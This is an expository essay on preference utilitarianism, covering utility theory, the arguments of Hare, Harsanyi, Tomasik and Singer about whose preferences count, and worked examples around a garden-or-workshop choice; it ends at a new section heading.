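# Preference utilitarianism as one part of human ethics, and whose preferences count

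## Ethical standards as a utility function

Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that people should act so as to satisfy, as far as possible, the preferences of everyone their actions affect. It descends from the utilitarianism of the eighteenth-century English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they produce, but it replaces pleasure with what the affected parties want. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher R. M. Hare defended it, as did the philosopher Peter Singer for much of his career. Alexandra Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* summarises the view as holding that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the agent prefers, whether or not the agent knows or feels anything about it. If a father wants his estranged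 daughter to do well and she does, his preference is satisfied even if he never hears about it.

Preference utilitarianism, taken as the whole of ethics, would require an impartiality that few people show. Most people favour themselves and their families, keep promises that the other party has forgotten, and would mind the loss of an old forest even if nobody missed it. But they usually also care, to some degree, whether others get what they want. A more modest proposal is therefore that a person's ethical standards amount to a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and that the satisfaction of other agents' preferences is one of several terms in it. Whether ethical standards can take that form is partly a technical question. It also depends on which agents the term covers, which is harder to decide for hens and thermostats than for neighbours.

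### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". This differs from the claim that X is better than Y, which isn't tied to any agent, and from the claim that X is good, which doesn't compare X with anything. The things ranked are outcomes, meaning ways the world might turn out.

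Numbers can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she also likes A at least as much as C. Completeness is open to doubt in just the cases that matter to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

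The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. A dealer can repeat this until her money runs out. The argument assumes that she will always find some sum worth paying for the next swap, however much she has already lost, and a critic may deny that.

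If a person's preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes the person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls such a function ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three outcomes represent the same preferences as scores of 1, 2 and 900.

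Order alone will not do for weighing one agent's gain against another's loss, or for choosing when the results are uncertain. For that the numbers must also show how strong the preferences are, and the standard way to find out is to offer lotteries. Suppose a traveller ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Offer her Bangkok for certain, or a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, and Bangkok gets 0.75. This is also the lottery's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

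EU = Σ pₖ × u(outcomeₖ) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism allows the probabilities to be either objective chances or the person's own degrees of belief.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a theorem to justify ranking lotteries by this average. The theorem adds two conditions, continuity and independence, to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize the person likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prizes are. A person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected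 utility.

People do violate Independence, and they often stand by their choices. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, a ticket drawn from a hundred decides the prize. Many people take a sure $2,400 over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. When those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people choose the option with a chance of $2,500. The 66 tickets pay the same under both options each time, so the switch violates Independence, and no utility function can represent both choices as maximising expected utility.

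A utility function obtained from lotteries still has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. The traveller's Amsterdam could just as well get 1 and her Cardiff 5, in which case Bangkok gets 4. This new function, u′ = 4u + 1, represents exactly the same preferences. Changing the zero and the unit preserves the ratios between differences, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The entry *utility function*, on the online forum LessWrong, warns against mistaking utility for something an agent pursues. The utility of chocolate ice cream only records how strongly an agent pursues it relative to other things, and is not a further substance that the ice cream supplies.

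### Maximising utility and being a utilitarian

Broome (1991) recalls in *Utility* that Bentham originally used the word for a thing's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists now use "utility" in two senses. They use it for a person's wellbeing when they judge policies, and for the value of a function that represents her preferences when they explain her behaviour. In the second sense, what a person most prefers maximises her utility by definition, which does not show that it is good for her.

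Conflating the two meanings can affect how we judge risks. Suppose the goodness of a person's day equals the number of hours she spends on philosophy. If her lottery-based utility measured her good, a certain hour could be no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this implausible because the certain hour may well be better. In any case, the claim needs support beyond the definition of utility.

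A person can therefore be a utility maximiser whatever her morals. Her utility function may give high numbers to her own comfort, to the comfort of strangers or to something arbitrary, such as the number of lighthouses in Norway. The function also need not concern consequences in any narrow sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent lied to bring it about, so a person who refuses to lie, whatever the benefits, may still have a utility function.

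Utilitarianism, by contrast, specifies what a utility function must contain. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* divides the traditional doctrine into four principles. The first is that one should do the act with the best consequences. The second is that how good an outcome is depends only on how good it is for people, though almost every utilitarian today would add animals. The third is that this goodness is the total of individual wellbeing, G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …. The fourth is that a person's wellbeing is the surplus of pleasure over pain in her life. A person can maximise the expected value of her own utility function while rejecting all four principles.

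Preference utilitarians also add up gᵢ across individuals, but their gᵢ measures how far the world matches what individual i prefers, rather than i's pleasure. This usually agrees with the hedonistic version, because people mostly want what they expect to enjoy. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2006) estimates the overlap for his own selfish preferences at about 90 per cent. The two versions disagree about a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, or someone who declines to enter a machine that would give her blissful illusions for life. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi favours the preference version, arguing that people want real love and success and would not settle for a perfect illusion of them, though hedonists have replies.

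### What people ought to value and what they do value

Whether people's ethical standards include a term for the preferences of others is a psychological question, separate from the moral question of whether people ought to satisfy those preferences. Evidence on one does not settle the other. If every farmer in a country gave the preferences of hens no weight, that would not show whether the farmers were right, and a sound argument that hens count would not by itself change the farmers' standards. Bentham kept the two questions separate. Broome reports that Bentham seems to have believed that each person in fact pursues only their own wellbeing, yet Bentham proposed that the law should aim at the greatest total wellbeing.

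Economists use the axioms of expected utility theory both to predict choices and to advise on them, which can cause confusion. If enough people choose as Allais's gamblers do, the axioms fail as a description, but they may still be good advice because the gamblers may simply be making a mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a paper on how artificial agents could learn what humans value, raises a different doubt about utility functions as descriptions. It argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an observer can infer a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour, and that simple utility functions have obscured this. If so, a utility function might predict a person's choices correctly without explaining why she makes them.

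The opposite worry is that the description is too easy to satisfy. Almost any pattern of choice fits some utility function if we describe the outcomes finely enough. The collector who traded in a circle might say that the stamp she bought back after two swaps is a different thing from the stamp she started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two responses. One is to limit which differences between outcomes may count, and the other is to accept that the theory organises a person's desires and does not test them. On either response, the existence of a utility function is a weak result, and the more interesting claim is that the function has recognisable parts.

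### The general form

The simplest way to write those parts down is as a sum:

U = s × (own interest) + λ × Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ + V

U is the number the person assigns to an outcome. Her own interest has weight s. The middle part, the preference term, is the sum of the utilities uⱼ of every other agent j whose preferences count for their own sake, each multiplied by a moral weight wⱼ. This sum is multiplied by λ, the strength of her concern for others' preferences in general. V covers her other values, such as honesty, fairness or the survival of a forest. When the results of an act are uncertain, she compares acts by their expected U.

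Several familiar positions are special cases of this formula. For an egoist, λ and V are zero. For a preference utilitarian, s equals λ, every agent has the same weight, and V is zero. Others include the intrinsic value of nature in V. The online textbook chapter *near utilitarian alternatives* classes this view as a pluralist form of consequentialism. On a moderate version, a large enough environmental gain can outweigh a small loss of wellbeing.

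The formula leaves nearly all the moral questions open. It does not specify whether uⱼ should reflect the preferences an agent has or those the agent would have with full information, or whether to include preferences about other people's lives. The index j requires a way to tell what counts as an agent and what it prefers. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room at that temperature, and he would give its preference an extremely small weight rather than none. The weights wⱼ need a basis, perhaps intelligence, consciousness or likeness to humans. Adding the uⱼ together requires a common scale, which the preferences of separate agents do not provide by themselves. Some choices also determine which agents will exist, so the sum covers different agents under different options. The person also needs values for s and λ and some account of V.

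Some of this freedom is only notational. Multiplying s, λ and V by the same positive number changes no decision, so only their proportions matter. Doubling every wⱼ and halving λ also changes no decision, and a convention such as giving a human stranger a weight of 1 fixes the scale of the weights.

The freedom to choose V is a more serious problem. If V can be any function of outcomes, every utility function fits the formula, because V can make up any difference. For instance, an egalitarian who objects to the gap between rich and poor cannot express this in any single agent's entry, but can always include it in V. The model is a substantive claim about a person only if the same weights, the same λ and a reasonably short list of other values apply across her choices.

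### Mira's choice

To illustrate the formula, Mira can build a workshop on the plot behind her house or keep it as a garden. Her choice affects a neighbour, a stranger, a dog, ten hens and an irrigation controller, which opens and closes valves to hold the soil at a set moisture. The table shows each one's utility with the workshop minus its utility with the garden, so positive numbers count towards building.

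| Agent | Workshop minus garden | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Neighbour | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Stranger | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ten hens | −0.3 each | −3.0 |
| Irrigation controller | +1.0, if it has preferences at all | +1.0 or no entry |

Mira needs only the differences between utilities, because the arbitrary zeros cancel. For example, adding five to both of the neighbour's utilities leaves the −0.6 unchanged. The units do not cancel, and the table rests on an undefended assumption that one unit means the same for everyone in it.

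Suppose Mira counts only the three humans, and counts them equally. Then s and λ are both 1, the neighbour and the stranger have weight 1, every other weight is zero, and V is empty. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = +0.6, so she builds, because the gains to her and the stranger outweigh the neighbour's loss. If each hen counted as much as a person, the hens' combined −3.0 would outweigh that +0.6 five times over.

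## Choosing which preferences to count

Mira's table has a single number, −0.6, for what the neighbour would lose if she built the workshop. That number could reflect dislike of the noise of a saw, a false belief that the building will shade his tomatoes, or resentment at seeing Mira get what she wants. Before she adds his number to anyone else's, Mira has to decide which of these to count. The answer depends partly on why she should care about satisfying his preferences at all. Hare, Harsanyi and Tomasik give different reasons, which do not all support counting the same preferences.

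### Hare's argument from the meaning of "ought"

Hare, who taught moral philosophy at Oxford, tried to derive preference utilitarianism from the logic of moral language. On his account, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something prescribes it, which means that she wants it done more than she wants anything that conflicts with it. Moral prescriptions are also universalisable, so she must prescribe the same thing for every situation exactly like hers, including those in which she is in someone else's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts an early example in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison their debtors. B can simply decide to imprison A, but if he says that he ought to, he commits himself to C's imprisoning him, which he probably does not want.

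A fanatic could escape this early version by sincerely accepting prison for himself. Hare later tightened the argument, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), by treating ideals as preferences, weighted only by how strong and how common they are. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, tests the later version on a small case. A university teacher would like to cycle to a meeting, with a preference of strength 4. Two students, John and Mary, are already waiting and would rather he drove. Their preferences about his cycling have strengths −3 and −2. A preference utilitarian would tell him to drive, since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1.

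Hare tries to show that the teacher will reach the same conclusion if he is rational and well informed and thinks morally. The teacher imagines having John's circumstances, tastes and impatience, and then Mary's. Hare relies on a principle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard called Conditional Reflection: if the teacher fully knows what he would prefer in a hypothetical situation, he now has an equally strong preference about what should happen in it. So he has three preferences of his own, one for cycling as things are and two against it in the cases where he is John or Mary. He can then weigh them like any other conflicting wishes.

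Rabinowicz doubts both Conditional Reflection and the weighing. A person may know that if he were a sadist he would want to cause pain, without now wanting his sadistic self to succeed. We could restrict the principle to preferences that he does not regard as corrupt. But he would then need a way to pick out the acceptable preferences before the argument starts, and he cannot get that from the argument itself.

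This weighing is problematic because the three preferences concern three different situations and so do not conflict. If the teacher cycles today, he does not act against his preference about the hypothetical situation in which he is John. Universalisability does require him to prescribe the same act for all three situations, and Hare suggests that he try extending one of his preferences to all of them to see whether it survives. With one student waiting, this gives the utilitarian answer, because the stronger preference wins. With two, the preference for cycling is compared with −3 in one situation and −2 in the other. It is stronger than each but is never compared with their sum, so the teacher would cycle even though the students' preferences together outweigh his.

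Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Ingmar Persson suggests that the teacher pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat each possibility as equally likely. Cycling then has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so he drives. But Hare wanted the argument to rest on logic and the facts, without any make-believe. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg instead look for a single preference x, the same for all three situations, that departs as little as possible from the original three. Suppose we measure the departure as an ordinary distance in space:

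√[(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)²]

The best x is then the average, −1/3, and the teacher drives. If we add up the absolute differences instead, the best x is the middle value, −2, which gives the same decision. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the two measures give different results, since the average is +1, which favours the act, while the middle value is 0. The meaning of "ought" does not determine which measure to use. Rabinowicz also finds it puzzling that the utilitarian result needs a measure that gives extra weight to large deviations, because this looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians do not share.

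Zeno Vendler thought no repair was necessary. He held that imagining being John means imagining the same situation from another perspective, so the preferences do conflict. Rabinowicz answers that Conditional Reflection is plausible because a person is concerned for himself, and that this concern need not extend to someone else's perspective.

Even a repaired version of Hare's argument would bind only people who make moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone can avoid the argument's constraints by declining to make them. This is a serious problem for Hare, but it matters less if the preference term is one part of a person's standards. Mira can then give weight to the neighbour's preferences simply because she cares about them. To find out what they are, she can use Hare's method of imagining herself in the neighbour's situation with the neighbour's wants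 instead of her own.

### Authority over one's own good, and the Golden Rule

In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi defends a principle of preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for that person. He later argued that asking a competent adult to live by our values would be an unacceptable imposition, and that we have no rational basis for treating our preferences as a better standard of his interests than his own. His example is Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer may think that Peter has misjudged his talents or the job market. But if Peter has no wish to choose a career by the intrinsic worth of its subject, Harsanyi doubts that anyone could give a rational argument that he should.

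The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects that this gets the explanation backwards, since people want friendship because they think it is good for them. Harsanyi replies that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who could not enjoy each other's company. His reply shows that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, but Scanlon could accept that without agreeing that desire makes friendship good.

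Preference autonomy also does not by itself give Mira a reason to promote her neighbour's good, since it is only a principle about what is good for him. Harsanyi supplies that reason with separate theorems about impartial choice. The principle gives the neighbour authority only over his own good, so it does not support any wish he has that Mira fail.

Tomasik appeals to the Golden Rule. He ultimately wants his own preferences satisfied, even when that doesn't make him happier, so he thinks the kindest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs. He also imagines a universe whose only inhabitant, Chris, believes he has a duty to build domino towers. Since no other ethical belief exists there, Tomasik thinks that in some sense Chris ought to build them. He then adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers and who holds her belief twice as strongly as Chris holds his. Tomasik argues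 that her belief in some sense exists twice as much, so it deserves twice the consideration, and it is best if nobody builds the towers. Extending this reasoning to any finite number of beings gives preference utilitarianism.

Both steps of the domino example are weak. Being the only ethical belief in a universe does not make Chris's belief correct, and it is unclear why a more strongly held belief should deserve more consideration. The Golden Rule is more persuasive, but it leads to preference utilitarianism only for people who want the same thing for themselves as Tomasik does. Someone who wants others to make her happy, even against her stated wishes, could apply the same rule and become a hedonist. The rule also covers more preferences than Harsanyi's principle, because people often want their preferences about other people and distant events satisfied too.

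### Actual and informed preferences

Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. B would do nothing for him, and Harsanyi holds that Ron's informed preference is for A. In the earlier essay, Harsanyi called informed preferences true preferences, and also required careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Hare similarly counts the desires that people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused.

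If Mira's neighbour objects only because he wrongly thinks the workshop will shade his tomatoes, his informed preferences give her no reason to keep the garden. He may still be upset until he learns the truth. Harsanyi would weigh such mistaken displeasure according to the neighbour's own informed preferences, and expects that it would then count for less than displeasure based on fact.

Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. Harsanyi infers it from the person's other preferences and from what knowledgeable people choose, but the observer has to rely on her own beliefs about the facts, so observers with different beliefs may assign different informed preferences to the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there may be no way to determine what someone would want with indefinitely more information. Tomasik concedes that different methods of idealising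 preferences can give very different results, but he would rather pick a plausible method than give up on idealisation.

How the options are described also matters. The philosopher James Griffin gives the example of a man who doesn't like caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. If his informed preference is for caviar, then serving it to him now would seem to benefit him, but it wouldn't. Harsanyi answers that the man has an informed preference for caviar with a trained palate, but not for caviar without one.

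Another worry is that people who claim to know what others would want may override those people's actual preferences. Harsanyi distinguishes between defining a person's interests and being permitted to enforce them. He accepts coercion to prevent self-harm only if the self-harm would be utterly intolerable or would seriously harm bystanders. In his view, one may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink but has no right to use force to stop the alcoholic from drinking.

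### Feelings, judgements and choices

Better information does not settle every conflict between a person's desires. Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who knows the risks, decides after much thought that he should quit, seeks medical help, and goes on smoking. Jack may feel the desire to smoke more intensely, and he acts on it. But if he had to choose which desire to satisfy, he would choose the desire to quit, and Harsanyi takes that choice to show what Jack prefers.

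The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test, under which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the consequences of satisfying it. An addict's craving might well pass this test. Harsanyi objects that the addict's own judgement about whether to break the habit should decide the matter, regardless of the result of a psychological procedure outside his control. Harsanyi also disregards what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

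Counting only considered judgements works in Jack's case but leaves out most animals. Tomasik imagines a mouse that is in pain and presumably never thinks "I wish this pain would stop". The pain still matters to the mouse, so Tomasik counts implicit preferences. If Mira counted only judgements, she would probably leave the dog and the ten hens out of her table before asking whether they matter.

Counting only the preferences that people show in their choices would leave out some humans. A patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can hardly move, has almost no way to act on what he wants, yet he may want things as much as anyone. Counting felt desires would include both the mouse and the patient, but people have many preferences that they rarely feel. Tomasik's example is the preference not to hang upside down from an elephant's trunk. People seem to have endlessly many such preferences,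 and he asks how anyone could count them, unless they all reduce to a few basic ones such as avoiding injury.

Feelings, judgements and choices also give different measures of how strong a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who feels like doing something but doesn't do it with someone who does it without noticing any wish to, and doubts that we can say whose preference is stronger. The lottery method measures what people choose, or say they would choose, and can miss how intensely they feel. Mira might use considered judgements for agents that can make them and felt desires for the rest, but then the neighbour's number and the hens' numbers would measure different things.

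### Wishes about things a person never learns

Tomasik describes a grandfather whose dying wish, which only you hear, is to leave his fortune to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, the law will give you part of the money, which you can donate to important charities. Tomasik asks whether ignoring the wish would be wrong apart from the bad effects lying usually has and the benefits of a culture that respects dying wishes. The grandfather trusted you and will never feel disappointed, but he wanted his grandson to have the money, and believing that this would happen doesn't fulfil that wish. Tomasik leans towards thinking that ignoring it would be wrong, because he wants his own preferences about the world carried out, though he admits that people disagree.

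In another of his cases, this one involving a living person, a friend goes to take a shower and leaves you in a room with a diary marked private. If you were certain that nobody would find out and that reading it would not affect your friendship or your later behaviour, a hedonist who judges each act by its effects might see nothing wrong with reading it. A preference utilitarian can object that your friend wants the diary to stay unread.

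If a preference can count even when the person never learns whether it was satisfied, it is hard to say which preferences to exclude. Someone might prefer that the galaxy contain an even number of stars, but his life hardly goes better if it does. Harsanyi reports that Derek Parfit, Griffin and Scanlon would limit a person's utility to preferences about conditions that significantly affect his own life. Harsanyi finds this limit reasonable but perhaps unnecessary, because sensible people give remote matters very low priority. That claim is doubtful. Tomasik mentions deep ecologists who want nature left untouched even if no human is there to see it, and some of them may care about this more than about most of their own affairs.

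The limit works well for the diary, which is plainly part of the friend's life, but its implications for the dead are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a version that counts any preference a person has about himself. That version would count the pharaoh Cheops's wish for a big funeral but not his preferences about strangers. The grandfather's wish falls between these, since the money is his but the benefit would go to someone else. Hare was inclined to give weight to all preferences. His method requires us to imagine being in another person's position with all that person's wants, with no obvious reason to leave out the remote ones.

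### Perverse preferences

Tomasik's hardest case is a pig whose overriding desire is to be brutally tortured. The desire is not a mistake, and it grows stronger during the torture, even though the pig is in agony throughout and gets no pleasure from it. A theory that counts whatever an agent prefers seems to imply that we should torture the pig.

In response, Tomasik suggests that an animal's mind could work this way if the signal from its emotional centre changed from negative to positive on the way to the centre that controls behaviour. He compares decisions to elections among the parts of a brain, and regards this one as rigged. If we go by what the emotional parts register, we should stop the torture.

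This gives the right answer about the pig, but it also allows outsiders to overrule people. Suppose that your neurons would on balance accept a kick in the knee in return for a day at an amusement park, but you refuse the deal. Tomasik's intuition is that nobody should force you. If instead you want the deal but your neurons would dislike the kick more than they would enjoy the rides, he is more inclined to stop you. Both judgments favor avoiding the kick, whether you or your neurons object to it, so they seem to come largely from an aversion to suffering.

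Harsanyi's treatment of odd preferences raises a similar suspicion. John Rawls imagined a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. Harsanyi attributes this to a psychological disturbance, and holds that such an explanation becomes more plausible the more pointless a behaviour seems. Pointlessness may be good evidence of compulsion. But if the man is calm, informed and content, disregarding his preference would mean relying on an observer's view of what is worth doing, and preference autonomy should rule that out.

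### Spite and goodwill

Hare gives even a sadist's desires weight in proportion to their strength. In his essay in the same collection as Harsanyi's, he argues that these desires would hardly ever prevail, because the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, the sadist can often find a substitute or a cure, and satisfying his desires has enormous side effects. Hare also considers a Nazi whose desire not to have Jews around is intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that removing them would cause. His theory implies that this desire ought to prevail, but he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had desires so intense. He adds that ordinary moral intuitions developed for ordinary cases, so they are no guide to such unrealistic ones.

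Hare's reply depends on the victim's loss outweighing the spectators' gains, which may not happen even when nobody's desires are unusually strong. If one victim loses 5 and a thousand spectators each gain 0.01 from watching, the total is +5. The side effects might still make the spectacle wrong, but many people would condemn it before counting them.

Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, even if people would still hold them when fully informed. He argues that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person stays in the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality. But someone has to decide which feelings are hostile. If Mira had promised to keep the garden, the neighbour's resentment might be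 a fair response to a broken promise. Harsanyi's rule therefore requires some moral judgements before anyone adds up preferences.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a broader distinction, between personal preferences about one's own life and external preferences about what happens to others. Excluding external preferences removes kind wishes along with cruel ones. In one of Dworkin's examples, people who do not swim want a new swimming pool because they admire athletes. If their wishes count, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and again from her admirers' preferences. Harsanyi later also excluded all external preferences from the social sum, but left open whether they belong in a person's own utility function.

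A small calculation shows how goodwill can inflate a total. Ann gains 1, and Ann and Ben each add half of the other's utility to their own:

u(Ann) = 1 + ½ u(Ben)
u(Ben) = ½ u(Ann)

The solution is 4/3 for Ann and 2/3 for Ben, which makes a total of 2, although the only original gain was Ann's 1. A person with no friends who gained 1 would add only 1 to the total, so maximising the total would favour popular people.

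The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that only part of this is double counting. If Ben becomes happier because Ann is doing well, his happiness is a further benefit and belongs in the sum. If he prefers that she do well regardless of how it makes him feel, Ng would leave that preference out, because the sum already includes Ann's welfare. Tomasik is less worried. He suggests that double counting may seem strange only because we imagine everyone caring about everyone, whereas much of most people's concern is for themselves. This self-concern makes the effect smaller, but people with friends still have an advantage.

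A drawback of excluding goodwill is that fulfilling a father's wish for his estranged daughter to do well would add nothing to the total. A preference utilitarian who counts a wish for an untouched forest also needs to explain why the father's wish should not count. One possible explanation is that counting it would count the daughter's success twice, since she already wants it herself, whereas nobody else's preference covers the forest for its own sake. But this applies only to wishes that match what the other person wants, so it does not explain why spite, which opposes what the other person wants, should be left out.

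Sen and Williams offer a reason that does apply to spite. In their example, Mr A does not want to read a certain book, and he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They argue that the greater strength of his second desire need not make it morally more important, because what Ms B reads is for her to decide. They also point out that anyone who ranks desires this way no longer treats utility as the only measure of what matters, and so has given up utilitarianism.

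Mira can accept that, since the preference term is only one part of her standards. She could remove the neighbour's resentment from his entry, or keep it there and include the importance of letting people decide about their own land in V. The first option means the resentment never counts, however intense it is, while under the second it could still prevail if it were strong enough.

Suppose that −0.4 of the neighbour's −0.6 is resentment and the rest is dislike of the noise, and that the stranger's +0.2 is entirely goodwill towards Mira. The table shows the sum for the three humans when Mira applies each filter, with her own +1.0 unchanged.

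| What Mira counts | Neighbour | Stranger | Human sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| All except resentment | −0.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Neither resentment nor goodwill | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

If Mira considers only the humans, she builds in every case. The filters would change her decision if the workshop were worth only +0.3 to her. Counting everything would then give −0.1, and she would keep the garden. Leaving out the resentment would make the sum +0.3, and leaving out the goodwill as well would make it +0.1, so she would build either way.

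### The case for returning to happiness

Ng uses the corrections to preferences to argue for hedonism. He argues that if we may set aside preferences that come from ignorance, we should also discount those that come from irrational tendencies, such as giving too little weight to one's future welfare or pursuing biological fitness at the expense of welfare. He thinks that once we make these corrections and exclude pure concern for others, only the preference for happiness is left. But a fully informed monk may still prefer fasting to comfort, and Ng can call this preference irrational only if he already assumes that the monk's welfare consists in happiness.

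Hedonists also reply that people may refuse the experience machine, which offers a lifetime of blissful illusions, because they expect it to break down, because others in the real world need them, or because they are attached to the life they have now. The last explanation is supported by the finding that people are much more willing to stay in the machine if told they are already in it. But these replies do not cover every version of the case. In one version, someone lives a happy and accomplished life, and a machine plays a recording of her experiences to a second person who has been attached to it since birth, with a little extra pleasure at the end. Hedonism implies that the second life is better. Many people disagree, and neither fear of breakdown nor attachment to the familiar explains why.

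Harsanyi's complaint that a happiness theory cannot allow for true altruism is less convincing. He argues that parents who make sacrifices for their children are mainly seeking the children's happiness, not their own. A hedonist can accept this account of their motives and still hold that only happiness makes anyone's life go well.

People with pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant, and Tomasik does not think such pain is very bad. This suggests to him that pain is bad partly because the sufferer wants it to stop, so even hedonism involves a preference. But a hedonist can still count only preferences of this kind, which are part of an experience, and leave out the grandfather's wish and the friend's diary.

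Singer eventually took the hedonist side. Philosophize This!'s *The moral evolution of a philosopher* traces his path from an early hedonistic utilitarianism, which based morality on feelings, through Hare's prescriptivism to a belief in objective moral truths. In Oxford University Press's *Is pleasure all that matters?*, the philosopher Roger Crisp recalls Singer's view, held for many years, that satisfying certain preferences is what makes the lives of persons good for them. That view helped Singer explain why killing a person is wrong even if she never realises she is being killed, since it frustrates her preference to go on living.

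Singer began to doubt preference utilitarianism while preparing the third edition of his book *Practical Ethics*. He changed his mind in discussions with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek while they were writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), a study of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. He discussed the change in *Being a utilitarian in the real world* (2013), an episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking. According to Tomasik, Singer said there that only consciously experienced events matter, though he understands hedonic experience more broadly than raw pleasure and pain.

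His change of mind about the nature of morality may also have made preferences less central. On Hare's account, moral judgements express preferences, so thinking morally about others means taking on theirs. If moral truths are objective, this argument for satisfying preferences is no longer available. Singer and de Lazari-Radek instead defend impartial rationalism, which bases impartial concern on reason, in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016). A rationalist could still hold that preferences are what matter, so the case for hedonism depends on the claim about conscious experience. Anyone who thinks that reading the diary wrongs the friend has a reason to reject that claim.

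Mira could follow Singer and let uⱼ measure experiences instead of preferences. The sum would still include the neighbour's annoyance at the noise and any misery his resentment causes him. It would exclude the irrigation controller unless the controller has experiences. If she keeps counting preferences, she cannot exclude the controller merely for lacking experiences. It acts to keep the soil at a set moisture, and she needs some way to tell whether that amounts to a preference.

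## Identifying agents and what they prefer

Economists and game theorists usually begin with a list of agents and a utility function for each. Mira's table does the same, with a row for the neighbour, a row for the dog and a doubtful row for the irrigation controller. But all of these are physical objects, like the soil and the fence, and a complete description of their particles would not contain a list of agents or their preferences. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, calls the usual approach dualist because it places agents outside the physical world, the way players are outside a board game.

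The blogger niplav (2023) divides the difficulty into an identification problem (which physical structures have preferences?) and a location problem (where in those structures are the preferences?). If we judge purely by behaviour, every physical system has preferences, and a stone at rest at the bottom of a hill has satisfied its preferences. Counting only things that look like agents doesn't fully solve the problem. Evolution looks rather like an agent that aims to multiply DNA, as niplav points out, but we don't seem obliged to spend resources on copying DNA for it.

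### The intentional stance

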